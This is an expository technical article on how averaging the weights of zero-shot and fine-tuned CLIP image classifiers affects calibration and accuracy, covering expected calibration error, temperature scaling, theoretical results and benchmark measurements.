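# Calibration gains when interpolating zero-shot and fine-tuned classifier weights

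## Weight interpolation and how calibration is measured

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks of the same architecture by averaging their corresponding parameters. In image recognition, the two networks are usually a large pretrained classifier and a copy trained further on labelled examples of one task. The averaged model often classifies unfamiliar kinds of image more accurately than either network. A classifier also assigns a probability to each answer, and it is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. Averaging could also improve calibration, and this improvement could partly explain the gain in accuracy. Testing either idea takes care because the usual measure of calibration has biases that depend on a model's accuracy.

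### Zero-shot CLIP, fine-tuning and the average of the two

Most of this work uses OpenAI's CLIP as the pretrained model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every matching pair, and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

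This allows "zero-shot" classification, which here means classifying images without any training on the task. One writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", encodes the captions, and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. The stacked caption vectors are the weights of a linear classifier. The wording of the captions affects accuracy somewhat, since a class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, includes both the bird and the machine called a crane). Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by putting the names into a sentence and averaging over 80 different sentences.

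CLIP's cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so on their own they would give 1,000 classes nearly equal probabilities. CLIP therefore multiplies them by a scale factor, capped at 100, which is learned along with the weights in pretraining. The zero-shot model's confidence on ImageNet, and therefore its calibration, depends on a scale factor learned for a different task, matching images to texts within a large batch.

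Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and continues training on labelled images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this with the ImageNet training set. Their θ0 holds the weights of CLIP's image encoder together with the linear classifier built from the captions, and θ1 holds the same weights after fine-tuning. In end-to-end fine-tuning all of these weights change. In the cheaper variant only the linear classifier does. Their method, WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", then uses a model with the weights

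(1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1

where the mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fine-tuned). The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either endpoint.

When fine-tuning has changed only the linear classifier, averaging the weights gives exactly the same class scores as averaging the two models' scores, because the scores are linear in the weights that differ. This does not hold after end-to-end fine-tuning, because the encoder's output is not linear in its weights. If two networks are trained from separate random weights, their average usually performs no better than an untrained network. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy nevertheless stays high all the way from θ0 to θ1 in their models, though no theorem guarantees it. This is probably because the fine-tuned model began its training at θ0.

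They tested the averages on ImageNet, the reference data, and on five test sets with shifted data:

- ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs whose makers closely followed the original ImageNet procedure.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet Sketch replaces the photographs with sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
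- ImageNet-A collects natural images from 200 classes that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

For CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the strongest CLIP model that Radford and colleagues trained, Wortsman and colleagues measured these accuracies, in per cent, with end-to-end fine-tuning:

| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Averaged (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
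| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning gains almost 10 points on ImageNet but loses almost 5 on the shifted data. The averaged model keeps the whole ImageNet gain and scores 3.5 points above the zero-shot model on the shifted data. It beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six test sets, though its lead over the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R is only 0.4 points. The exact value of α hardly matters, since the best single value for the five shifts would have raised their mean only to 77.4%.

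Calibration may be relevant to interpolation because, when the zero-shot and fine-tuned models disagree about an image, an average of their scores tends to favor the answer of whichever model has the larger lead for its own answer. The average then does well if the model with the larger lead is usually right.

### Confidence and expected calibration error

A classifier with K classes produces K numbers for each image, its logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

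probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. This definition covers only the predicted class, so a perfectly calibrated model can still assign inaccurate probabilities to the other classes.

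Confidence varies continuously, and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. To estimate the error one therefore sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions, accₘ is the share of them that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence.

For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.90 and 40 with confidence 0.60. If 45 of the first group and 20 of the second are right, the accuracies are 0.75 and 0.50. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

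Papers sometimes report only a model's average confidence and its accuracy. The absolute difference between these two numbers is a lower bound on the model's ECE. Average confidence minus accuracy is a weighted sum of the per-bin differences confₘ − accₘ, and ECE is the same sum with the absolute value of each difference. Overconfident and underconfident bins therefore offset each other in the first sum but not in ECE. If no bins err in opposite directions, the gap equals the ECE. In the example, both bins are overconfident, so the gap between average confidence (0.78) and accuracy (0.65) equals the ECE of 0.13.

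Suppose instead that 33 of the forty less confident predictions had been right. Their accuracy would be 0.825, above their confidence of 0.60. Average confidence and overall accuracy would now agree exactly, at 0.78, but the ECE would rise to 0.18. A zero gap between the two is therefore no evidence of calibration, although a large gap proves miscalibration whatever bins one chooses. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove more generally in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that pooling predictions into bins never increases the calibration error. The overall gap is the case of a single bin.

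### Temperature scaling

Miscalibrated models are often too confident, or not confident enough, nearly everywhere. Temperature scaling, a simple correction popularised by Guo and colleagues, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2 these become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and with T = 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. All K probabilities approach 1/K as T grows, and the confidence approaches 1 as T shrinks towards zero.

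Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class, so it cannot change accuracy. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and so does the softmax, because the exponential function is increasing and the denominator is the same for every class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only method that transforms the logits linearly without ever changing a prediction.

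To choose T, one minimises the negative log-likelihood (defined below) on labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is an easy problem with a single solution if the model gets at least one of those examples wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so a calibration set that is too small can make an overconfident model worse. The examples normally come from the reference data, and the resulting T may not suit sketches or paintings.

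An averaged model could have a lower ECE than the fine-tuned model only because its logits are smaller overall. In that case, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, would give the fine-tuned model the same benefit without averaging. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports ECE both before and after temperature scaling for a related reason. In its comparison of 180 image models, general over- or underconfidence hid differences between model families until temperature scaling corrected for it.

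Rescaling a model's logits doesn't change that model's own predictions, but it can change the predictions obtained by averaging its logits with another model's. Suppose the zero-shot logits for two classes are (1, 0) and the fine-tuned logits are (0, 1.5). Their average is (0.5, 0.75), which favours the second class. If the fine-tuned logits are first divided by 2, the average becomes (0.5, 0.375), which favours the first class, even though neither model's own prediction has changed. A change in one model's confidence can therefore alter the accuracy of the average, which makes it possible for calibration to play a causal role.

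### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

A model that reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every prediction would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not show which answers to doubt. Two older scores take this shortcoming into account.

The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct class. The loss on an example is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. It is also the usual training loss for classifiers, where it is called cross-entropy, and Wortsman and colleagues used it to fine-tune their models.

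That double role helps explain overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its negative log-likelihood on the same test images got worse. Accuracy can therefore improve while the predicted probabilities get worse, so a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

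The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. In its simplest form, with F for the confidence and Y equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, it splits into two parts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the split as

E[(F − Y)²] = E[Var(Y | F)] + E[(F − E[Y | F])²]

The second part is the calibration term, the squared distance between each confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. The first part, sharpness, is the uncertainty that remains about whether an answer is right once one knows its confidence. Lower is better for both. (Names vary in this literature: in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) the first part is the "refinement error", and "sharpness" means something else.)

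For the 100 predictions above, the calibration term is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0175 and the sharpness term is 0.6 × 0.1875 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2125, for a Brier score of 0.23. Perfect recalibration would change the confidences to 0.75 and 0.50 and lower the score to 0.2125. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy of 0.65 would also give an ECE of zero, but the Brier score would be 0.2275, barely better than the uncorrected model's 0.23. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration term. As *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out, it cannot directly recover information about the input that the model's scores have lost.

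Both scores improve when accuracy improves, so a more accurate averaged model will tend to have a better Brier score even if its calibration is no better. Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a straight line that predicts each score from the classification error and comparing the residuals.

### Why ECE estimates are fragile

Binning pushes the estimate down. Within a bin, predictions that are too confident cancel against others that are not confident enough, as they do in the overall gap. Kumar and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with a network called VGG16, after recalibrating it. With 15 bins, a common choice, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, and finer bins showed it to be at least twice that. (They used a squared version of the error in this test and found the same pattern for ECE.)

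A small sample, by contrast, tends to inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions in a bin, each with confidence 0.50, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.50 by about 0.04 on average. Because ECE takes absolute values, these errors add up across bins instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time, and usually got an ECE well above zero. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a badly calibrated bin, chance errors sometimes widen the gap between confidence and accuracy and sometimes narrow it, so they mostly average out. Noise therefore tends to make a well-calibrated model's advantage over a poorly calibrated one look smaller than it is.

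More bins reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and the shifted sets differ in size. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. They had 40,000 test images for ImageNet, or 400 per bin, but only 7,500 for ImageNet-A, or 75 per bin. In a bin where half the predictions are right, chance alone would contribute about 0.02 on ImageNet and 0.046 on ImageNet-A. This difference could account for part of any rise in ECE from ImageNet to ImageNet-A.

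The most awkward problem for interpolation is that the upward bias depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues derived it for the squared version of ECE. In a bin with nᵢ predictions, the bias is

(1 / nᵢ) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2·Cov[C, A])

where C is the confidence and A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of A is largest when half the predictions are right and shrinks as accuracy rises beyond that. A more accurate model's confidence also tends to follow its correctness more closely, which makes the covariance larger and the bias smaller still. In an appendix they show that for models with at least 50% accuracy, and with enough bins, higher accuracy means less bias.

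Among networks in the BiT family, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between classification error and ECE after temperature scaling, but whether the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins.

An averaged model is usually more accurate than its endpoints on shifted data, so its estimated ECE comes out slightly lower even if its calibration is no better. As a rough estimate, if both models were perfectly calibrated and every bin held 100 predictions at the model's overall accuracy, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.037 for the fine-tuned model and 0.034 for the average, using their shifted accuracies of 68.6% and 76.9% from the table. That difference of 0.003 could explain a small fall in ECE but not a large one. Small differences are common once temperature scaling has removed most of the error. For three versions of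 one BiT network, for example, Minderer and colleagues report values of 0.024, 0.027 and 0.031.

Two models should be compared on the same test images with the same binning rule, and ECE values from papers with different rules are not comparable. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions over bins of equal width, along with estimators that correct for the bias. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses no bins. It trains a second model to recalibrate the first and measures on fresh data how much this helps. On average, its estimate cannot exceed the true error, and it was the most accurate of five methods in tests with more than two classes where the true error was known. It came out after most of the experiments on interpolated CLIP models.

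## What theory says about confidence and accuracy on the path

Theory fully explains confidence and accuracy along the interpolation path when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and partly explains them for whole networks. In the last-layer case, changing one endpoint's confidence relative to the other's has exactly the same effect on accuracy as changing the mixing coefficient.

### When fine-tuning changes only the classifier

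Write g(x) for the output of CLIP's image encoder on an image x, and W₀ and W₁ for the weights of the linear classifier before and after fine-tuning. If the encoder stays fixed, the interpolated model's logits are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)·g(x)ᵀW₀ + α·g(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side averages the two models' logits, which makes this version of WiSE-FT an ordinary output ensemble, as Wortsman and colleagues point out.

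Suppose there are three classes and A is correct. The zero-shot model prefers A and the fine-tuned model prefers B:

| Model | Logits for A, B, C | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4, 2, 1 | A | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned | 2, 7, 1 | B | 0.99 |
| Equal average | 3, 4.5, 1 | B | 0.80 |
| Equal average, then divided by 3 | 1, 1.5, 0.33 | B | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned, divided by 3 | 0.67, 2.33, 0.33 | B | 0.76 |
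| Equal average of zero-shot and fine-tuned divided by 3 | 2.33, 2.17, 0.67 | A | 0.49 |

If the zero-shot model's logit for class A is 2 higher than for class B, and the fine-tuned model's logit for B is 5 higher than for A, an equal average of their logits predicts B. Dividing the fine-tuned logits by 3 before averaging reduces that model's margin to 1.67, and the prediction changes to A. Dividing the logits by 3 after averaging lowers the confidence but leaves the prediction at B.

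If B had been the correct class, dividing the fine-tuned logits by 3 would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Lowering the fine-tuned model's confidence raises the accuracy of the average only if it corrects more predictions than it makes wrong. That is more likely on sketches than on ImageNet, where the fine-tuned model is much more accurate than the zero-shot one.

### Endpoint temperature and the mixing coefficient

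Write f₀ for the zero-shot logits and f₁ for the fine-tuned logits, and divide f₁ by a temperature T before averaging. Then

(1 − α)·f₀ + (α/T)·f₁ = c·[(1 − α′)·f₀ + α′·f₁]

where c = (1 − α) + α/T and α′ = (α/T)/c. The factor c acts like a temperature, so the average makes the same predictions as an average of the original models with mixing coefficient α′.

With α = 0.5 and T = 3, c is 2/3 and α′ is 0.25. In the example, an average with α = 0.25 and no temperature has logits of 3.5, 3.25 and 1, which are 1.5 times those in the last row of the table. This average also predicts A, with a confidence of 0.54 instead of 0.49.

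Changing an endpoint's temperature thus has the same effect on accuracy as changing the mixing coefficient. Starting from α = 0.5, raising T from near zero to very large values moves α′ from near 1 to near 0, so a sweep over every α already covers every temperature. Fitting a temperature could still help to choose α without labelled sketches or paintings. But if calibrating the fine-tuned model before averaging at α = 0.5 raises accuracy, the gain may show only that a smaller α would have been better.

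The identity requires one temperature for all images. A method that set a separate temperature for each image would in effect give each image its own α, and could beat any single fixed α. The identity also fails for ensembles that average probabilities, because dividing the logits by T does not multiply all the probabilities by a common factor.

Calibrated endpoints make α = 0.5 the best choice in at least one case. Suppose the classes are equally common, the two models use evidence that is independent given the class, and each model gives the true class probabilities for its own evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given all the evidence is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. Multiplying probabilities means adding logits, so averaging the two models' logits equally ranks the classes correctly. If the fine-tuned logits are T times too large, setting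 α to 1/(1 + T), again 0.25 for T = 3, restores the correct ranking.

Real endpoints are unlikely to meet these conditions, because θ1 started as a copy of θ0 and both models receive the same image. At the opposite extreme, the fine-tuned model might use all of the zero-shot model's evidence and more. The best α would then be 1, even if both models were well calibrated.

The endpoints' relative confidence can contribute to the accuracy gain, because it affects which endpoint determines the averaged model's prediction when they disagree. The averaged model's own calibration cannot cause the gain, since temperature scaling changes its confidence without changing its predictions. A low ECE for the averaged model is no evidence that relative confidence caused the gain, because ECE does not measure whether either endpoint had too much influence.

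### Weight averages and output ensembles of whole networks

End-to-end fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the identity between temperature and α no longer holds. Dividing the fine-tuned model's logits by T is the same as dividing its classifier weights by T. Averaging the two networks then mixes the classifiers in the proportion α′ but the encoders in the proportion α, so the resulting network usually isn't on the interpolation path.

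Averaging weights also stops being the same as averaging logits. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared the two for 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings. The weight average, or model soup, had a mean accuracy of 51.5% on the five shifted test sets, against 50.8% for the output ensemble. On ImageNet, the ensemble was more accurate, with 81.2% against 80.0%.

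To study the difference, they derived an approximation for two models, which need not both be fine-tuned:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) · (−L″_soup + β²·E[Var(Δf)])

Here L_soup and L_ens are the cross-entropy losses of the weight average and the output ensemble, so L_soup − L_ens is positive when the ensemble is better. L″_soup is the second derivative of L_soup with respect to α, which measures how sharply the loss curves along the path. Δf = f₁ − f₀ is the vector of logit differences between the endpoints. Its variance for one image is the variance of its entries across classes, weighted by the probabilities that the weight-averaged model assigns, and E averages this variance over images. The inverse temperature β = 1/T multiplies the logits of both combined models before the loss is computed.

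The loss can curve along the path for two reasons: cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, and the logits may change nonlinearly with α. Only the second makes a weight average differ from an ensemble, whose logits move in a straight line from f₀ to f₁. The variance term is the curvature that comes from cross-entropy, so subtracting it from the total leaves the curvature due to nonlinear logits. The derivation treats the difference in loss as linear in the difference between the logits, and assumes that the logits are roughly quadratic in α and not too far from linear. If they are exactly linear, the two terms cancel and the weight average equals the ensemble, as it does when only the classifier changes.

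Confidence affects the formula through its variance term, which always favours the ensemble. The variance is small when the averaged model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the term favours the ensemble less when the weight average is confident, whether or not its predictions are right. The formula compares the weight average only with the ensemble, and does not show that either is more accurate than the endpoints.

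Raising β can increase or decrease the term, because β² grows while the variance falls. For the equal average in the three-class example, going from β = 1 to β = 2 reduces the variance from 7.5 to 2.2 but raises the term from 7.5 to 8.9. At β = 3, the term drops to 4.8.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, with eleven values of α, on ImageNet and the five shifted test sets. Six of the pairs joined a fine-tuned model to its own starting point, much as WiSE-FT does. For each pair, α and test set, they chose the β that minimised the weight average's loss on that same test set. Excluding models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and usually had the right sign. With β fixed at 1, the formula predicted the difference in error far less well.

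Their reason for including β was that they wanted to predict accuracy, and β changes the loss without changing any prediction. That calibration improved the forecast is therefore no sign that it made the models more accurate. It removed a source of variation in the loss that has nothing to do with accuracy. (In the same paper, soups did not improve calibration the way ensembles did.)

### An endpoint that is too confident

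*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified model to show how an overconfident endpoint can harm a weight average. Images in the model have invariant features, such as an animal's shape, which always match the class, and spurious features, such as the background, which match the class in the reference data but not always elsewhere. In shifted data, each spurious feature keeps its class's usual value with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes the usual value of one of the three classes, chosen at random, so it indicates any given wrong class with probability p/3.

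Each classifier selects some of the features and fits a linear layer to them on unlimited reference data. The features are orthogonal and of equal length, and the noise is negligible, so each selected feature in effect adds one vote for the class it points to.

In their main example, each of two models uses two invariant and three spurious features, and they have none in common. A single model always gives the correct class two votes. It fails if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class. If two of them do and the third points to the other wrong class, there is a tie, which noise decides. The average has four invariant votes and six spurious ones, and fails much less often. With p = 0.9, counting the cases gives an accuracy of 86.5% for each model and 97.3% for the average, in line with the simulations that Lin and colleagues ran. (Their printed formula for a single model,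 1 − p³/9, would give 91.9%. It appears to be an error for 1 − 5p³/27.)

Both models are equally confident here, so this gain of almost 11 points comes from the models making different mistakes, not from calibration. The average can be right even when both models are wrong. If the first class is correct, for example, logits of (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) both give the wrong answer, but their average of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gives the right one. Lin and colleagues found a substantial share of such images in each of the five shifted test sets when they applied WiSE-FT to CLIP. Choosing the more confident model's answer could not have corrected these errors.

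In their Proposition 4, one of the two models is overconfident because its feature weights and classifier weights are both multiplied by λ ≥ 1. This multiplies its logits by λ² without changing its own predictions. For example, if its logits are 2, 1 and 1, setting λ = √5 raises its confidence from 0.58 to 0.99. By the proposition, any λ above √5 lowers the equal weight average's accuracy on shifted data by more than 34p³/729 compared with λ = 1, a bound of about 3.4 percentage points at p = 0.9.

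If all three of the overconfident model's spurious features point to the same wrong class, that class leads the correct one by three votes to two. The other model can put the correct class ahead by at most five votes, two from invariant features and three from spurious ones. Once λ² exceeds the threshold of 5, the overconfident model's one-vote lead outweighs those five votes, and the other model can no longer correct the mistake. Counting the remaining cases at p = 0.9 gives the lopsided average an accuracy of 93.5%. This is worse than the balanced average but still much better than either model alone, because the less confident model continues to break ties.

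Proposition 4 also describes the effect of changing the mixing coefficient. An equal average of θ0 and λθ1 is proportional to the point on the original path with α = λ/(1 + λ), and in this model multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the logits. Setting λ to √5 therefore gives the same predicted classes as moving α from 0.5 to about 0.69. In deep networks, multiplying the weights by a constant can do more than rescale the logits, and an overconfident fine-tuned CLIP model differs from a calibrated one in more than the size of its weights. The proposition therefore cannot predict how much accuracy WiSE-FT loses to overconfidence. Lin and colleagues also rescaled real CLIP models.

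Balance is best in this example partly because the two models are equally good. Lin and colleagues also show that an equal average can do worse than the better model if the other has learned no invariant features. Giving the better model more influence would then help, even if that influence came from overconfidence.

### A shared bound on calibration and classification error

Calibration and accuracy might also improve together because something else improves both. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, offer a theorem that points this way. It is about binary classifiers in general, not averaged models. The classifier gives a probability h(x) that the label y is 1, and its calibration error is the mean squared difference between h(x) and the output of an ideally calibrated predictor. With high probability, according to the theorem,

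calibration error on shifted data ≤ calibration error on reference data + d/σ_min + Δ + a term that shrinks with more reference data

Here d is the number of features, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the features, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference data. σ_min is close to zero if some features are nearly redundant. Δ is the lowest combined error on both kinds of data that any single classifier of the allowed type can reach.

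The same right-hand side also bounds

(mean squared classification error on shifted data) + E[c²] − 1

where c is the actual frequency of y = 1 among inputs that receive the same prediction. Oh and colleagues conclude that varied features and good calibration on the reference data should improve both calibration and accuracy on shifted data. The theorem assumes that each feature taken singly has the same distribution in both kinds of data, that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, and that h is a sum of functions of single features.

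The bound is too large to constrain the calibration error. Each rescaled feature has variance 1, so the diagonal of the covariance matrix adds up to d. The d singular values also add up to d, so the smallest is at most 1 and d/σ_min is at least d. For a classifier with 512 features, the bound is therefore greater than 512, while the calibration error, a squared difference between two probabilities, can never exceed 1. Oh and colleagues concede that the bound looks loose. Most of the looseness comes from the step where the proof replaces the difference between two errors, which is at most 1, with their ratio, which it assumes to be at least 1.

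The proof also applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not satisfy it. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.5. Adding factors of two would fix the error but make the bound even looser.

The two inequalities are also the same, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a common cause. The paper splits the squared classification error into the calibration error plus 1 − E[c²], so adding E[c²] − 1 to the classification error gives back the calibration error. The theorem does not bound E[c²] separately, so it does not bound the classification error separately either. Even if the two errors did share a bound, one could fall while the other stayed the same.

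Oh and colleagues supported the theorem with a test on 111 small networks. They generated data with 1,000 Gaussian features, of which 800 carried information about the label, and flipped 15% of the labels at random. For the shifted data they moved the means of 400 informative features and halved the other 400. Some networks trained with an orthogonality term, which discourages redundant features, some with self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy to curb overconfidence, and some with both or neither. The best networks of each kind, averaged over three runs, had these errors:

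| Training | ECE, reference | Squared error, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.167 | 0.258 | 0.248 |
| Orthogonality | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| Self-distillation | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.172 |
| Both | 0.139 | 0.188 | 0.160 |

Across all 111 networks, the average of 1/σ_min and reference ECE, each put on a common scale, correlated strongly with both errors on the shifted data. The experiment does not quite test the theorem, because moving the means and halving features changes the distributions of individual features, which the theorem assumes stay the same. The reported values of σ_min also range from 2.1 to 6.6, but the theorem's σ_min cannot exceed 1, so the experiment must have measured a different quantity.

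The correlation shows that some changes to training can improve calibration and squared error together, as one would expect if the two improvements had a common cause. But the networks with self-distillation alone had the best calibration on the reference data and still had a higher squared error on the shifted data than those with orthogonality alone. Each change to training could also affect the features, confidence and accuracy at once, so the experiment cannot separate a common cause from an effect of calibration on accuracy.

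## Benchmark measurements of calibration error on the path

Interpolation usually lowers a fine-tuned CLIP model's ECE on shifted data, but not to the zero-shot model's level, even where the interpolated model is more accurate than both. The most useful measurements come from an appendix by Oh and colleagues, who interpolated models from four fine-tuning methods, using one value of α per method. How much interpolation can improve calibration depends on how poorly calibrated the fine-tuned model is beforehand.

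### Confidence at the two endpoints

Lin and colleagues plotted average confidence against accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet. The zero-shot model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned model was overconfident, especially on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.37 and its average confidence was above 0.7, so its ECE was at least 0.33.

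Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, measured both ECE and negative log-likelihood for the same kind of model. The values below show the change from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over five training runs:

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 68.2 → 82.8 | 0.019 → 0.034 | 1.18 → 0.62 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.0 → 72.6 | 0.023 → 0.075 | 1.49 → 1.13 |
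| ImageNet-R | 76.3 → 68.5 | 0.039 → 0.066 | 0.93 → 1.44 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.1 → 39.2 | 0.076 → 0.234 | 1.93 → 2.77 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 46.7 → 48.0 | 0.045 → 0.159 | 2.25 → 2.55 |

Fine-tuning raised ECE on every test set. Negative log-likelihood still improved on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and accuracy rose by more than 10 points on both. On sketches, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, and ECE and negative log-likelihood both got worse. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, so average confidence on sketches was at most 0.51 for the zero-shot model and at most 0.64 for the fine-tuned model.

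Nam and colleagues repeated the comparison on DomainNet, with photographs as the reference data and paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches as the shifted data. Fine-tuning hardly changed ECE on the photographs (0.025 before, 0.024 after), but it raised the mean ECE over the four shifted sets from 0.044 to 0.158. Good calibration on the reference data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on shifted data.

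Overconfidence after fine-tuning is not peculiar to ViT-B/16 either. For an older type of CLIP network, ResNet-50, Oh and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning raised the mean ECE on five shifted test sets from 0.096 to 0.280. For ViT-L/14 the mean rose from 0.071 to either 0.204 or 0.252. (The main text and the appendix swap the results of two fine-tuning methods for this model.)

A model can be better calibrated than another but less accurate. Nam and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with knowledge distillation, training it partly to reproduce the zero-shot model's probabilities. On ImageNet-R, this model's ECE was 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the zero-shot model, but its accuracy was 3.4 points lower and its negative log-likelihood was worse.

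### Margins and softmax confidence

In the original WiSE-FT experiments, Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident than the fine-tuned model on shifted data but less confident on ImageNet. This seems to conflict with the results of Lin and colleagues, but the two groups fine-tuned different parts of the network and measured confidence differently.

Wortsman and colleagues made this comparison with a fine-tuned linear classifier on top of an unchanged encoder. Fine-tuning only the classifier lowers accuracy on shifted data much less than the end-to-end fine-tuning that Lin and colleagues studied. With ViT-L/14@336px, the fine-tuned linear classifier had a mean accuracy of 72.6% on the five shifts, 0.8 points below the zero-shot model, whereas end-to-end fine-tuning lost almost 5 points.

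Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence by the margin, the difference between a model's largest and second-largest logits, averaged over images. They avoided softmax probabilities because WiSE-FT combines the two models before the softmax. They built CLIP's learned scale factor into the zero-shot model's classifier weights, so its margins are on the scale that matters when the two models are averaged.

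A larger margin does not always mean a higher softmax confidence. If a model's top logit is 3 above a single rival and far above all other classes, its confidence is about 0.95. If another model's top logit is 4 above each of 100 rivals, its confidence is only about 0.35. When averaged over images, the model with the larger margin can also have the lower confidence, because margins have no upper limit but confidence cannot exceed 1. A few images with huge margins can raise the average margin a lot while hardly changing the average confidence.

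A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its own accuracy, whereas Wortsman and colleagues compare one model's margins with another's. The fine-tuned model could therefore be overconfident on sketches and still have smaller margins than the zero-shot model.

The accuracy of the average depends more on relative margins than on calibration. For images on which the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned linear classifier disagreed, Wortsman and colleagues counted how often the equal average agreed with each. It agreed more often with the linear classifier on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and with the zero-shot model on the other four test sets. In all six cases, the model it agreed with more often had the higher overall accuracy. On ImageNet-R, for instance, the zero-shot model scored 89.0% and the linear classifier 85.3%. This suggests that relative confidence helps the average when only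 the classifier changes, although the counts do not measure how often the predictions it agreed with were correct.

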